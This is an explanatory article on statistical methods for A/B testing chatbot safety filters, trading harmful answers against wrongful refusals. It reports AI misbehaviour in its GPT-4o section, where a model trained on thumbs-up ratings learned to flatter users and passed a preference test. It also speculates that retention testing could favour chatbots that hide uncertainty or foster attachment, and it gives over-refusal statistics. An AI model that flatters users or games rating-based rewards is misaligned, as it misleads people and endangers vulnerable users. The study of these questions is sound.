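| Filter | Harmful answers per 100,000 | Harmless conversations blocked per 100,000 | Total cost if L = 10c | Total cost if L = 1,000c |
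|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30 | 200 | 500c | 30,200c |
| Strict | 10 | 1,000 | 1,100c | 11,000c |
| Relaxed | 32 | 120 | 440c | 32,120c |
| Lenient | 36 | 40 | 400c | 36,040c |

One rule is to combine both errors in a weighted score and choose the filter with the lowest total. This rule picks the lenient filter when L = 10c and the strict one when L = 1,000c. Experimenters call a single score used this way an overall evaluation criterion. A major advantage is that the company has to state its weights. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify makes such decisions and explain that a single score can be awkward because agreeing on one takes long research and a complicated score is hard for experimenters to interpret.

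For a safety filter, the score can also be extremely noisy. With 100,000 conversations in each arm and about 30 harmful answers expected in both, chance alone will typically make the two counts differ by about 8. At L = 1,000c, that is a difference of nearly 8,000c in the score. Eliminating all 200 wrong refusals would change the score by only 200c, so the test could not detect even that improvement from the total score.

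A second rule is to set a limit on harm and, among the filters that meet it, choose the one with the fewest wrong refusals. A limit of 40 harmful answers per 100,000 selects the lenient filter, and a limit of 20 selects the strict one. Anthropic's researchers did the reverse for their 2025 classifiers, catching as many attacks as they could under limits on over-refusal. A limit is easy to explain and enforce. But under a limit of 40, 39 harmful answers count as no worse than 1, while 41 are unacceptable. A limit also implies how many wrong refusals the company would accept to prevent one harmful answer, and the company may never notice this trade-off because nobody had to write it down. In a real test, the upper end of the confidence interval for the harm rate should be below the limit, since the measured rate may be low by luck.

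The third rule requires non-inferiority on harm and an improvement on over-refusal. Non-inferiority means that the new version is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Non-inferiority tests are common in medicine, and the European Medicines Agency warns in its *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) that the name is misleading, because passing does not show that the new treatment is at least as good as the old. If the margin is 5 extra harmful answers per 100,000, the relaxed filter passes because it adds only 2 and blocks fewer harmless conversations. The lenient filter fails because it adds 6. The strict filter is by far the safest of the four, but it fails because it blocks more harmless conversations. This version of the rule therefore suits only changes meant to reduce over-refusal. For a change meant to reduce harm, the company should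 instead require an improvement on harm and non-inferiority on over-refusal.

Because measured harm rates vary by chance, the whole confidence interval for the difference between them must be below the margin. If each arm has a million conversations and 300 harmful answers, the 95% interval runs from about 4.8 fewer to 4.8 more harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, and the new filter passes. If each arm has 100,000 conversations and 30 harmful answers, the interval extends to about 15 more per 100,000, and the filter fails. An ordinary significance test would show "no significant difference" in both cases, even though the smaller experiment did not rule out a 50% increase in harm.

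The margin has to come from a judgment about consequences. The European Medicines Agency does not allow a wider margin for a small study, because the number of participants doesn't change how much an outcome matters. It also accepts that something demonstrably worse can pass, as a new filter would if the interval ran from 1 to 4 extra harmful answers. In the agency's view, anyone who finds this unacceptable has chosen the wrong margin. As an extra safeguard, Spotify also tests the same metrics for outright deterioration. Small increases in harm can also accumulate when a company releases filters often. Five releases that each add 4 harmful answers per 100,000 would all pass against their predecessors, but together they would raise the rate from 30 to 50. Comparing each new filter with one fixed reference version would prevent this.

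A good filter can fail a test by chance, and the risk grows with the number of tests it must pass. If the tests of harm and over-refusal are independent and each has 80% power, a filter that should pass both will do so only 64% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues show that a company should correct for this by planning each test with higher power. With two tests, 90% power for each guarantees such a filter at least an 80% chance of passing both. The significance level of the non-inferiority tests needs no correction, because a filter has to pass all of them.

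For treatments that prevent death or irreversible illness, the European Medicines Agency finds it very difficult to justify a margin of any size. It still does not reject margins altogether, because staying with the old treatment also carries a risk, namely that the old one is worse. It allows a margin more readily if the new product is clearly better in some other important respect, which is the same structure as the third rule. (The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft replacement, on which the agency took comments until May 2026.)

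For common and fairly mild harms, such as insults, the third rule is probably best, because it makes the company state how much extra harm it would tolerate and then show that the actual increase is smaller. For help with weapons, the harmful event may never occur in either arm, so the company would do better to set a strict limit, have red teams test the filters against it beforehand, and use the live experiment only to choose among those that pass.

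### More than refused or answered

All three rules need a count of each type of error, but companies often have only a count of refusals, which is a poor measure of safety. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both errors on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark that also includes some toxic prompts. The table shows results for five of the models they tested.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given a harmful answer |
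|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refuses far more than Qwen and is also far less safe. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two errors was −0.03, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate carries essentially no information about its vulnerability. That conclusion is a little too strong, because with 21 models the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The result also doesn't mean that a company can loosen its filter without allowing more harm, because differences in quality between the models hide the trade-off within each one.

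Harm is also harder to measure than over-refusal. Two judge models' estimates of how often each model over-refused had a correlation of 0.99, but their estimates of how often it gave harmful answers had a correlation of only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated rate of harmful answers was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. A non-inferiority test on harm could pass or fail depending on which judge the company used.

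A refusal count can credit a filter with refusals that came from the model behind it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two separately. On one model, a filter that could read images appeared to stop 100 of 100 harmful requests, and a text-only filter appeared to stop 91. The image-reading filter had produced 99 of its refusals, but the model had declined all 91 of the others without the text-only filter's help. This distinction is easy to make because a system's logs can record whether the filter replaced the answer.

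People react differently to different kinds of refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 participants rated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. The researchers assigned each request a motive. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone looking for material to use against a particular group. Participants then rated one of the five kinds of response described earlier for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration. Flat refusals got the worst ratings. Partial compliance, a general answer without usable detail, lowered positive ratings less than half as much. The assigned motive made very little difference overall, and people preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious.

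This last result is a reason not to choose between filters by user satisfaction. The participants, all in the United States, were role-playing in single exchanges with prepared answers. Real attackers might react differently, but there is no obvious reason they would be less pleased to get what they wanted.

Another problem with partial compliance, as this study defines it, is that the answer is deliberately vague and never mentions that anything is missing. Users may like it partly because they don't realize they have been refused. Anthropic tells Claude that it may decline without giving reasons but should make clear when it isn't helping fully. An experiment that rewards only user satisfaction could favor the less honest filter.

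OpenAI has trained models to give partial answers more openly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in training a model either to comply or to refuse. OpenAI's older model, o3, answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance, but refused to give the same information when the request was worded more suspiciously. Safe-completion training focuses on the safety of the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. The model learns to answer fully, to give general guidance without operational detail, or to decline and suggest something safer. Asked the fireworks question, GPT-5 named the details it would not give and offered a checklist for talking to suppliers.

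During this training, one grader scores each answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is h × s. With invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0) earns 0, a flat refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) earns 0.1, and a safe general explanation (h = 0.6, s = 1) earns 0.6. Multiplying the scores means a seriously unsafe answer earns nothing, but an answer with a minor violation (h = 1, s = 0.9) can still earn more than a perfectly safe one that is less useful (h = 0.8, s = 1).

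The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared GPT-5 with o3, and two smaller models with each other. The smaller pair is better evidence because those models differed only in safety training, while GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. On a sample of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. However, automated grading showed a small loss of safety on malicious requests about illicit behavior, which the researchers think consists mostly of less serious failures.

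Their measures are useful for live tests too. Helpfulness is scored from 1 to 4, for safe answers only. A flat refusal scores 1, and a reply that offers safety education without helping with the task scores 2. On malicious requests, average helpfulness rose by more than a point, though much of that may come from better refusals rather than more help to malicious people. Unsafe answers are graded separately for severity. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A company that graded a sample of conversations from each arm this way could count a useful partial answer as a fraction of c and a trivial violation as a fraction of L.

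### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented mistake with an A/B test involved a new version of a model rather than a filter, but the company faced the same kind of choice between measures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the case for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

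In early 2025, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. They picked the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

HH then went to the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Its members thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI says, more mildly, that some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly check for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. The company chose to rely on the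 good numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, called GG, had the problem too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

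During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Several other changes, including better use of memory, had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the flattery worse when combined. OpenAI then evaluated the model with an A/B test that relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned from such ratings to flatter people will probably score well on a test that counts thumbs-up clicks.

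The test may well have been right about what it measured. The users who complained loudest are not a random sample, and perhaps the average person did like HH. But the test didn't count sycophantic answers in each arm, and OpenAI's pre-release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

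Average ratings could also hide serious harm, because the people most at risk were few. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 70 people in a test group of 100,000. If flattery harmed all of them and slightly pleased everyone else, the average rating would still go up.

OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. By August it reported that it had changed how it used feedback. These are sensible changes, and the most important is probably that a bad result on behavior can now stop a release that users like. For a safety filter, the equivalent is to let a rise in harmful answers stop a change that brings more people back.

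### Does A/B testing select for retention?

One critic of A/B testing sees a more general danger in the GPT-4o episode. Companies change their chatbots constantly, and every change has side effects. If a company keeps only the changes after which more users return, the product will evolve toward whatever brings people back, even if nobody intends it. Some of those changes will make the chatbot more useful, but others might make it agree too readily, hide its uncertainty so that people don't try a competitor, or encourage emotional attachment. These may often be easier ways to bring people back, because making a chatbot more useful is hard.

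The critic concedes that each A/B test exerts very little pressure on a model. A decision to keep or drop an update provides one bit of information, whereas training adjusts the model in a vast number of small steps. The critic doubts that A/B tests have shaped models much so far. The GPT-4o case supports this view, because the flattery came from training and the A/B test only failed to stop it.

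The concession is less reassuring when the company is tuning a filter. One bit is almost nothing compared with the billions of numbers in a language model, but a refusal threshold is a single number, and ten decisions between two options can pick one setting from 1,024. If refusals drive some people away and the company always keeps the version with more returning users, a short series of tests could make the filter much more lenient. Each step might look negligible, and none would need a new model.

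OpenAI defends return visits as a measure of usefulness in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The distinction between return visits and time spent is fair, because someone who gets a quick, correct answer may spend less time in the product and be more likely to use it again.

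But people also return to things that are bad for them. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a high rate of return doesn't mean that users are doing well. HH is stronger evidence of this, because it raised daily returns and OpenAI still decided within days that it was a worse product.

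The commercial pressure continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after users complained that the safer GPT-5 was cold, Nick Turley told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

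## How many conversations does it take to detect a rare harm?

To compare filters by how much harm they prevent, a company needs a test with enough harmful answers to show a difference. If 10 conversations in 100,000 end in a harmful answer, a test arm with 50,000 conversations will contain about five. A filter that prevents a fifth of them would prevent one, which the company couldn't distinguish from luck.

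### The sample-size formula

The usual way to work out how large a test must be is this formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of conversations in each arm, and p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates the company expects under the two filters. The first z-value is how many standard errors (the typical size of a chance error) the measured difference must be from zero to count as significant. At the 5% significance level it is 1.96. The second z-value sets the power. If the true difference were 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the measured difference below the cut-off half the time. Making the test large enough that the true difference is 0.84 standard errors more than that, or 2.8 in total, raises the power to 80%. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two arms. The difference between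 the rates is squared, so a company that wants to detect half the difference needs about four times as many conversations.

Suppose a new filter reduces harm from 10 to 8 per 100,000 conversations. The z-values add up to 2.80, and the square of that is 7.85. The brackets come to 0.00018 and the squared difference to 0.0000000004. The test therefore needs about 3.5 million conversations in each arm. *Statistical primer*, a guide to such calculations, uses a slightly different formula that gives almost the same answer at rates this low.

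| Change to detect | Conversations per arm | Expected events in the two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal rises from 0.05% to 0.10% | 47,000 | 24 and 47 |
| Harm falls from 10 to 5 per 100,000 | 471,000 | 47 and 24 |
| Harm falls from 10 to 8 per 100,000 | 3.5 million | 353 and 283 |
| Harm falls from 1 to 0.8 per 100,000 | 35 million | 353 and 283 |

The tests in the last two rows need the same number of harmful answers, although one harm is ten times rarer. For rare events, a test's ability to detect a change depends on how many of those events it collects. Detecting a 20% change takes roughly 640 harmful answers across both arms, and the rarer the harm, the longer the company must wait for them.

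The largest chatbots have enough traffic for some of these tests. But a person or a model has to label the conversations, and the test itself exposes people to harm. In the third row, users in the arm with the worse filter receive about 70 more harmful answers than users in the other arm.

### How rare are the harms?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group. As shares of messages, the figures were 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent (including implicit signs), and 0.03% for attachment. OpenAI warns that events this rare are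 hard to detect, and that small changes in how they are measured can change the estimates significantly.

These are rates of people in distress, and ChatGPT may answer most of them well. A filter test has to measure the rate of bad answers, which is lower. If 10% of the users with indicators of suicidal planning get a bad answer under one filter and 20% under another, the rate rises from 15 to 30 per 100,000 users. To detect even this doubling, the company needs about 157,000 users per arm, of whom only about 235 will have shown such indicators.

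*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues on OpenAI's replay method, reports rates of bad answers directly. A judge model labeled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 answers, along with the sample size that the formula gives for detecting a 20% fall.

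| Kind of harmful answer | Rate per 100,000 answers | Answers per arm to detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 320,000 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 910,000 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 2.2 million |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 5.2 | 6.8 million |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 9.5 million |

Larger changes are much easier to detect. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 cut undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. A test could detect a fall of that size from a starting rate of 10 per 100,000 with about 250,000 conversations per arm. A company may therefore be able to measure the effect of a major safety update using live traffic, but the effect of a small adjustment to a refusal threshold may be too small to detect.

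### Why a small test favors the looser filter

Refusals are more common than harmful answers, and changing a filter often shifts the refusal rate by a larger proportion. A sample sized to detect a change in refusals will therefore be far too small to detect a change in harmful answers.

Suppose a company tests a looser filter that halves over-refusal, from 0.10% to 0.05%, but doubles harmful answers, from 10 to 20 per 100,000 conversations. With 47,000 conversations per arm, the company has an 80% chance of detecting the drop in over-refusal. It can expect about 5 harmful answers under the current filter and 9 under the looser one, and a test suited to small counts would find that increase significant only about 16% of the time. If the company releases a filter whenever refusals fall significantly and harm does not rise significantly, it has about a two-in-three chance of releasing this one.

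The same test is biased against stricter filters. If a filter halves harm and doubles over-refusal, the test will usually show a significant rise in refusals and "no significant change" in harm, so the filter will seem to make refusals worse without reducing harm. A company that runs many such tests will gradually loosen its filter even if it ignores how many users return. Guo and Deng (2015), in *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, warn more generally that tests with too little power can create "false confidence about lack of negative effects".

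The remedy is to size the harm test separately. For a non-inferiority test with a margin of Δ, and two filters that are in fact equally safe, the formula becomes

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ².

This test is one-sided because only an increase in harm would make the new filter fail. At the 5% level, the first z-value is therefore 1.645. With a harm rate of 10 per 100,000 and a margin of 1 per 100,000 (10% of that rate), the company needs about 12.4 million conversations per arm. Under the stricter rule from the previous section, which requires the whole two-sided 95% interval to lie below the margin, it needs 15.7 million.

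*Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a formula of this kind and restricts it to rates that are not close to 0% or 100%. Harm rates are very close to 0%, but the formula should still be accurate here because each arm would contain more than 1,000 harmful answers.

A wider margin makes the test cheaper. The earlier example, with 30 harmful answers per 100,000 and a margin of 5, needs about 1.9 million conversations per arm. With only a million in each, an equally safe filter would pass about 53% of the time. Few companies would accept those odds for a filter they had spent months improving, so they will be tempted to widen the margin or drop the requirement. Both choices bring back the bias that the harm test was meant to remove. (A company can also reduce the numbers, for instance by labelling mainly the conversations where the two filters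 disagree.)

### Small counts and zero counts

The formulas above assume that chance errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, which they do poorly when an arm contains only a few harmful answers. If 3 in 100,000 conversations contain one, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 6.4 per 100,000, and a negative harm rate is impossible. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives a better interval, from 0.6 to 8.8. The normal approximation puts the upper end much too low, and that end matters most for safety.

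Comparing two equally large arms with an exact test is like testing whether a coin is fair. If the filters are equally safe, each harmful answer is equally likely to have come from either arm. With 14 harmful answers, a split of 10 to 4 is weak evidence of a difference, because a split at least that uneven would occur 18% of the time by chance. A split of 12 to 2 would be statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.013.

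The normal approximation can fail even with a large number of users. Jeunen (2025), in *t-Testing the Waters*, repeatedly split the records of about 2 million users of a consumer app at random into two groups. The groups had been treated alike, so a sound method should have found a significant difference at the 5% level in about 5% of the comparisons, with p-values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Across 50 types of event, with 5,000 random splits for each, the p-values were spread evenly for most types but not all, even with about a million users per group. The results tended to be worse for rare events, but rarity was only a rough guide to which types would have problems. A company can run the same check on its own harm counts before an experiment.

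The extreme case is an arm with no harmful answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This gives the rule of three: if nothing happens in n trials, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n. (The limit is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/n.)

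A company that checks 10,000 conversations and finds no harmful answer can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below 30 per 100,000. The existing filter in the first section's example had a harm rate of 30 per 100,000. To lower the limit to 1 per 100,000, the company would have to check 300,000 conversations and find no harmful answer.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, noting that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one event if the true rate is about 0.003%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 500 of the company's 10,000 harmless-looking conversations were with teenagers, the limit for teenagers is 0.6%, or 600 per 100,000.

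The rule assumes that the company would have recognized any harmful answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no adverse events to ask how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients it covered and for how long. For a chatbot, thoroughness depends on the judge model. If it misses half of all harmful answers, the limit is closer to 6/n.

### Many conversations from one user

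One person's conversations are not independent, as mentioned in the first section, and the calculations so far do not account for this. A novelist who writes violent scenes may trigger a filter every day, and someone in a mental health crisis may return to the same subject all week.

OpenAI's estimates suggest that such conversations can be concentrated among a small group of users. It estimated that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania. If the average active user sends 20 messages a week (an illustrative figure) and these messages came from users at random, they would involve about 0.2% of users. With only 0.07% of users affected, each would have sent about three such messages on average.

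Statisticians measure the lost information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per user, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations by the same person. The company multiplies its required sample size by the design effect. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the sample size stays the same. If all of a person's conversations have the same outcome, ρ is 1, and 50 of them provide no more information than one. With 10 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, which raises the required sample from 3.5 million conversations to 5.1 million.

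This underestimates the problem if a few people use the chatbot much more than everyone else. In that case, m should be the average number of conversations per user multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation divided by the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, m is 100 and the design effect is 5.95. The test then needs 21 million conversations per arm, even though the average user is no more active than before.

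One remedy is to count users instead, recording whether each one received any harmful answer during the test. The company can then use the original formula with users in place of conversations. This treats a user who received one harmful answer the same as one who received twenty, but it stops a single determined attacker from deciding the result.

Running a test for longer may help less than expected, because many of the extra conversations come from people already in it. Guo and Deng report that the chance variation in some measures stops shrinking after about two weeks. A company usually needs more users to learn more about a rare harm.

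### Checking the results every day

A company that gives people an untested filter will want to watch the harm count from the first day, but repeating an ordinary significance test as data come in raises the risk of a false alarm. A p-value cut-off of 0.05 limits that risk to 5% only if the company tests once, because each additional test is another opportunity for an extreme result to occur by chance. With five evenly spaced tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. If the company keeps collecting data and testing indefinitely, it is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

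*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a system at Netflix that tried new software on a small share of traffic. Its statistical tests were valid only if run once, but developers ran them repeatedly to catch problems early.

Sequential tests allow continuous monitoring. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, developed one for counts of events that suits harmful answers well. It uses the same coin as the exact test above. Each time a harmful answer appears, the company notes which arm it came from and updates a running score, which starts at 1. In its simplest form, with equal arms and a harmful answers in one and b in the other, the score is

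2ᵃ⁺ᵇ × a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

where a! means a × (a − 1) × … × 1. If the filters are equally safe, the score behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game, who has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The company can therefore look after every harmful answer and sound the alarm if the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test.

Sequential testing requires stronger evidence than the exact test does. A split of 12 to 2 was significant in the exact test, but its score is only 12, which is too low to trigger an alarm. A split of 14 to 2 scores 32, which is high enough. If a badly broken filter raised harm from 10 to 100 per 100,000 conversations, a typical split of 11 to 1 would trigger the alarm after only about 11,000 conversations per arm. Sequential testing is therefore very good at catching large increases in harm, but it can't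 detect a 20% increase in a small sample.

This test also works when the general level of harm changes during the experiment, as long as the change affects both arms in the same proportion. That is useful for chatbots because Williams and colleagues found that the rates of bad answers often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, though OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during those weeks. The test assumes that harmful answers are independent, so a company should count each user at most once here too.

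A confidence sequence gives the same protection to estimates. It is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the test, and in 95% of experiments all of them contain the true value. Each is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) applies a correction of this kind to experiments on two video apps. With the paper's settings, a difference measured on 7 million conversations would have to be about 3.8 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96. Tuning the method for a test of that size would lower the threshold to about 3.0.

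The rules for stopping can be asymmetrical. A false alarm about harm sends users back to the old filter and delays a release, while a missed increase in harm leaves people exposed to it. A company could accept a 10% risk of false alarms by lowering the cut-off to a score of 10. The 12 to 2 split would then stop the test.

An experiment should be much slower to stop for good news than for bad news. In the example of the looser filter, the improvement in refusals would probably be clear after 47,000 conversations per arm, long before there was enough data for a useful estimate of harm. Similarly, in their simulations of Spotify's method, Schultzberg and colleagues check for deterioration ten times during the experiment but test for success and non-inferiority only once, at the end.

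The company also needs a rule for ending a test in which nothing goes wrong. Lindon and colleagues note that a test that stops only when it finds a problem will probably run forever if there is none. They add a second rule that ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter in practice. This rule also sets a maximum sample size in advance, so whoever has the authority to stop the experiment knows how long it could last.

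### Testing twenty kinds of harm at once

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of bad behavior, including hate and lying about tools. If a company tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level and the new filter changes none of them, the company still has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each category must then meet a 0.25% threshold instead of 5%, and detecting a fall from 10 to 8 per 100,000 takes 6.7 million conversations per arm instead of 3.5 million. If the company applies the correction without enlarging the sample, it gets fewer false alarms but misses more real increases in harm, which is often a bad tradeoff for a safety filter.

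Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the decision rule. If an alarm in any category stops the release, there are 20 chances of a false alarm, and the correction makes sense. If the filter must pass a non-inferiority test in every category, the company should instead raise the power of each test, as with the two tests in the previous section. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that with ten independent tests at 80% power each, a filter that deserves to pass all of them will do so less than 11% of the time. With 20 tests, it will pass them all about 1% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all 20, each test needs about 99% power. For a harm with a rate of 10 per 100,000 and a 10% margin, that raises the requirement from 12.4 million conversations per arm to about 32 million.

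Searching for new kinds of misbehavior also takes many conversations. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that their list had missed no common failing of GPT-5.4. They allowed for up to ten unknown types and assumed that their audit would detect any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new types only at rates above roughly 2.9 per 100,000. The rule of three would have given 0.4 per 100,000, but it covers a single type and assumes that one occurrence is enough for the audit to detect it.

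A company might avoid these corrections by adding all the categories together. Williams and colleagues tracked 11 categories of disallowed content and unsafe responses to distress, which add up to about 312 bad answers per 100,000, ignoring any overlap. A test could detect a 20% fall in that total with only about 113,000 answers per arm. But sexual content and harassment make up more than half of the total. If unsafe help with suicide and self-harm doubled, from 3.7 to 7.4 per 100,000, the total would rise by about 1%, and the test would almost certainly miss it.

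## How can a test use fewer users and still trust its labels?

Two refusal thresholds treat a conversation differently only when its score falls between them, so most conversations in a large test carry no information about the change. Any difference between the arms outside that range is due to chance or to something that happened to the user earlier. A company that leaves out the conversations outside the range removes much of the chance variation and nearly all of the labelling.

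### Comparing the arms only inside the score band

Triggered analysis compares only the users or conversations that a change could affect. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe it as common practice for features that reach few people. To apply it to a refusal threshold, the company records the score of every request in both arms and works out whether each threshold would have refused it. It then compares the arms only on requests where the two decisions differ, which are those in the score band between the thresholds.

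Suppose the band holds 0.2% of conversations. In the looser arm, 5% of them end in a harmful answer. In the stricter arm the filter blocks the first request, but some users rephrase it, and 1% still end in a harmful answer. Other conversations add 10 harmful answers per 100,000 in both arms. With the usual 80% power, the company needs about 280 band conversations per arm, which it would find among about 140,000 conversations. If it judged all traffic instead, it would be comparing 20 harmful answers per 100,000 with 12, and would need about 390,000 conversations per arm. (With only about 14 harmful answers expected in one arm and 3 in the other, an exact test would need somewhat more than 280.)

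The number of users falls by almost two thirds, and the number of conversations to label falls from 390,000 to 280 per arm. To get the overall effect, the company multiplies the difference inside the band by the band's share of traffic. Here that is 4 percentage points × 0.2%, or 8 harmful answers per 100,000.

Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Zero to Hero*, give a rule of thumb that implies a much larger saving. If a change affects 5% of users, triggered analysis reduces the variance about 20-fold, so a band with 0.2% of conversations should reduce it 500-fold. The rule works for a measure such as visits, which varies among all users. It overstates the saving for harmful answers because nearly all the variation comes from the few conversations that contain one, and in this example many of those are in the band. The saving grows when there is more harm outside the band. With 100 harmful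 answers per 100,000 there, judging all traffic would take 2.6 million conversations per arm, while the triggered test would still take 140,000.

### When the comparison is fair

The arm a user is assigned to must not affect whether they enter the comparison. Someone whose request is blocked may send three more versions that all score inside the band. If the company counted requests, the stricter arm would contain more of them, disproportionately from persistent people. The company should start counting at each user's first request in the band. Both filters have treated the user identically until then, so the arm can't have affected who got there.

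*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes checking this condition by comparing how many units trigger in each arm. With equal arms, a split of 10,300 to 9,700 would occur by chance only about twice in 100,000 experiments, so the trigger or the logs are almost certainly faulty. Deng and colleagues warn that complicated triggers often produce such mismatches.

If the arms differ only in their threshold, the company can record both decisions by running one classifier. If they use different classifiers, it must run both on every request. Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, study this problem at Amazon, where running two models on billions of requests would be expensive. They ran the second model on only a random sample to estimate how often each product's results would differ, which cut the standard error by about 36% in a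 real experiment. A filter's classifier usually takes little enough computation to run on every request. The method would be more useful for comparing two system prompts, where finding out whether the other version would have refused means generating a second answer.

Triggered analysis misses effects outside the conversations it counts. A user who is refused today may avoid the subject tomorrow or may have learned a wording that gets past the filter. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), a study from LinkedIn, describes a broader version that counts everything users do after they first trigger, even on days when they don't trigger again. This would include the later conversations, but it would require more labelling and add more noise. It would still miss people who learn the wording from someone else.

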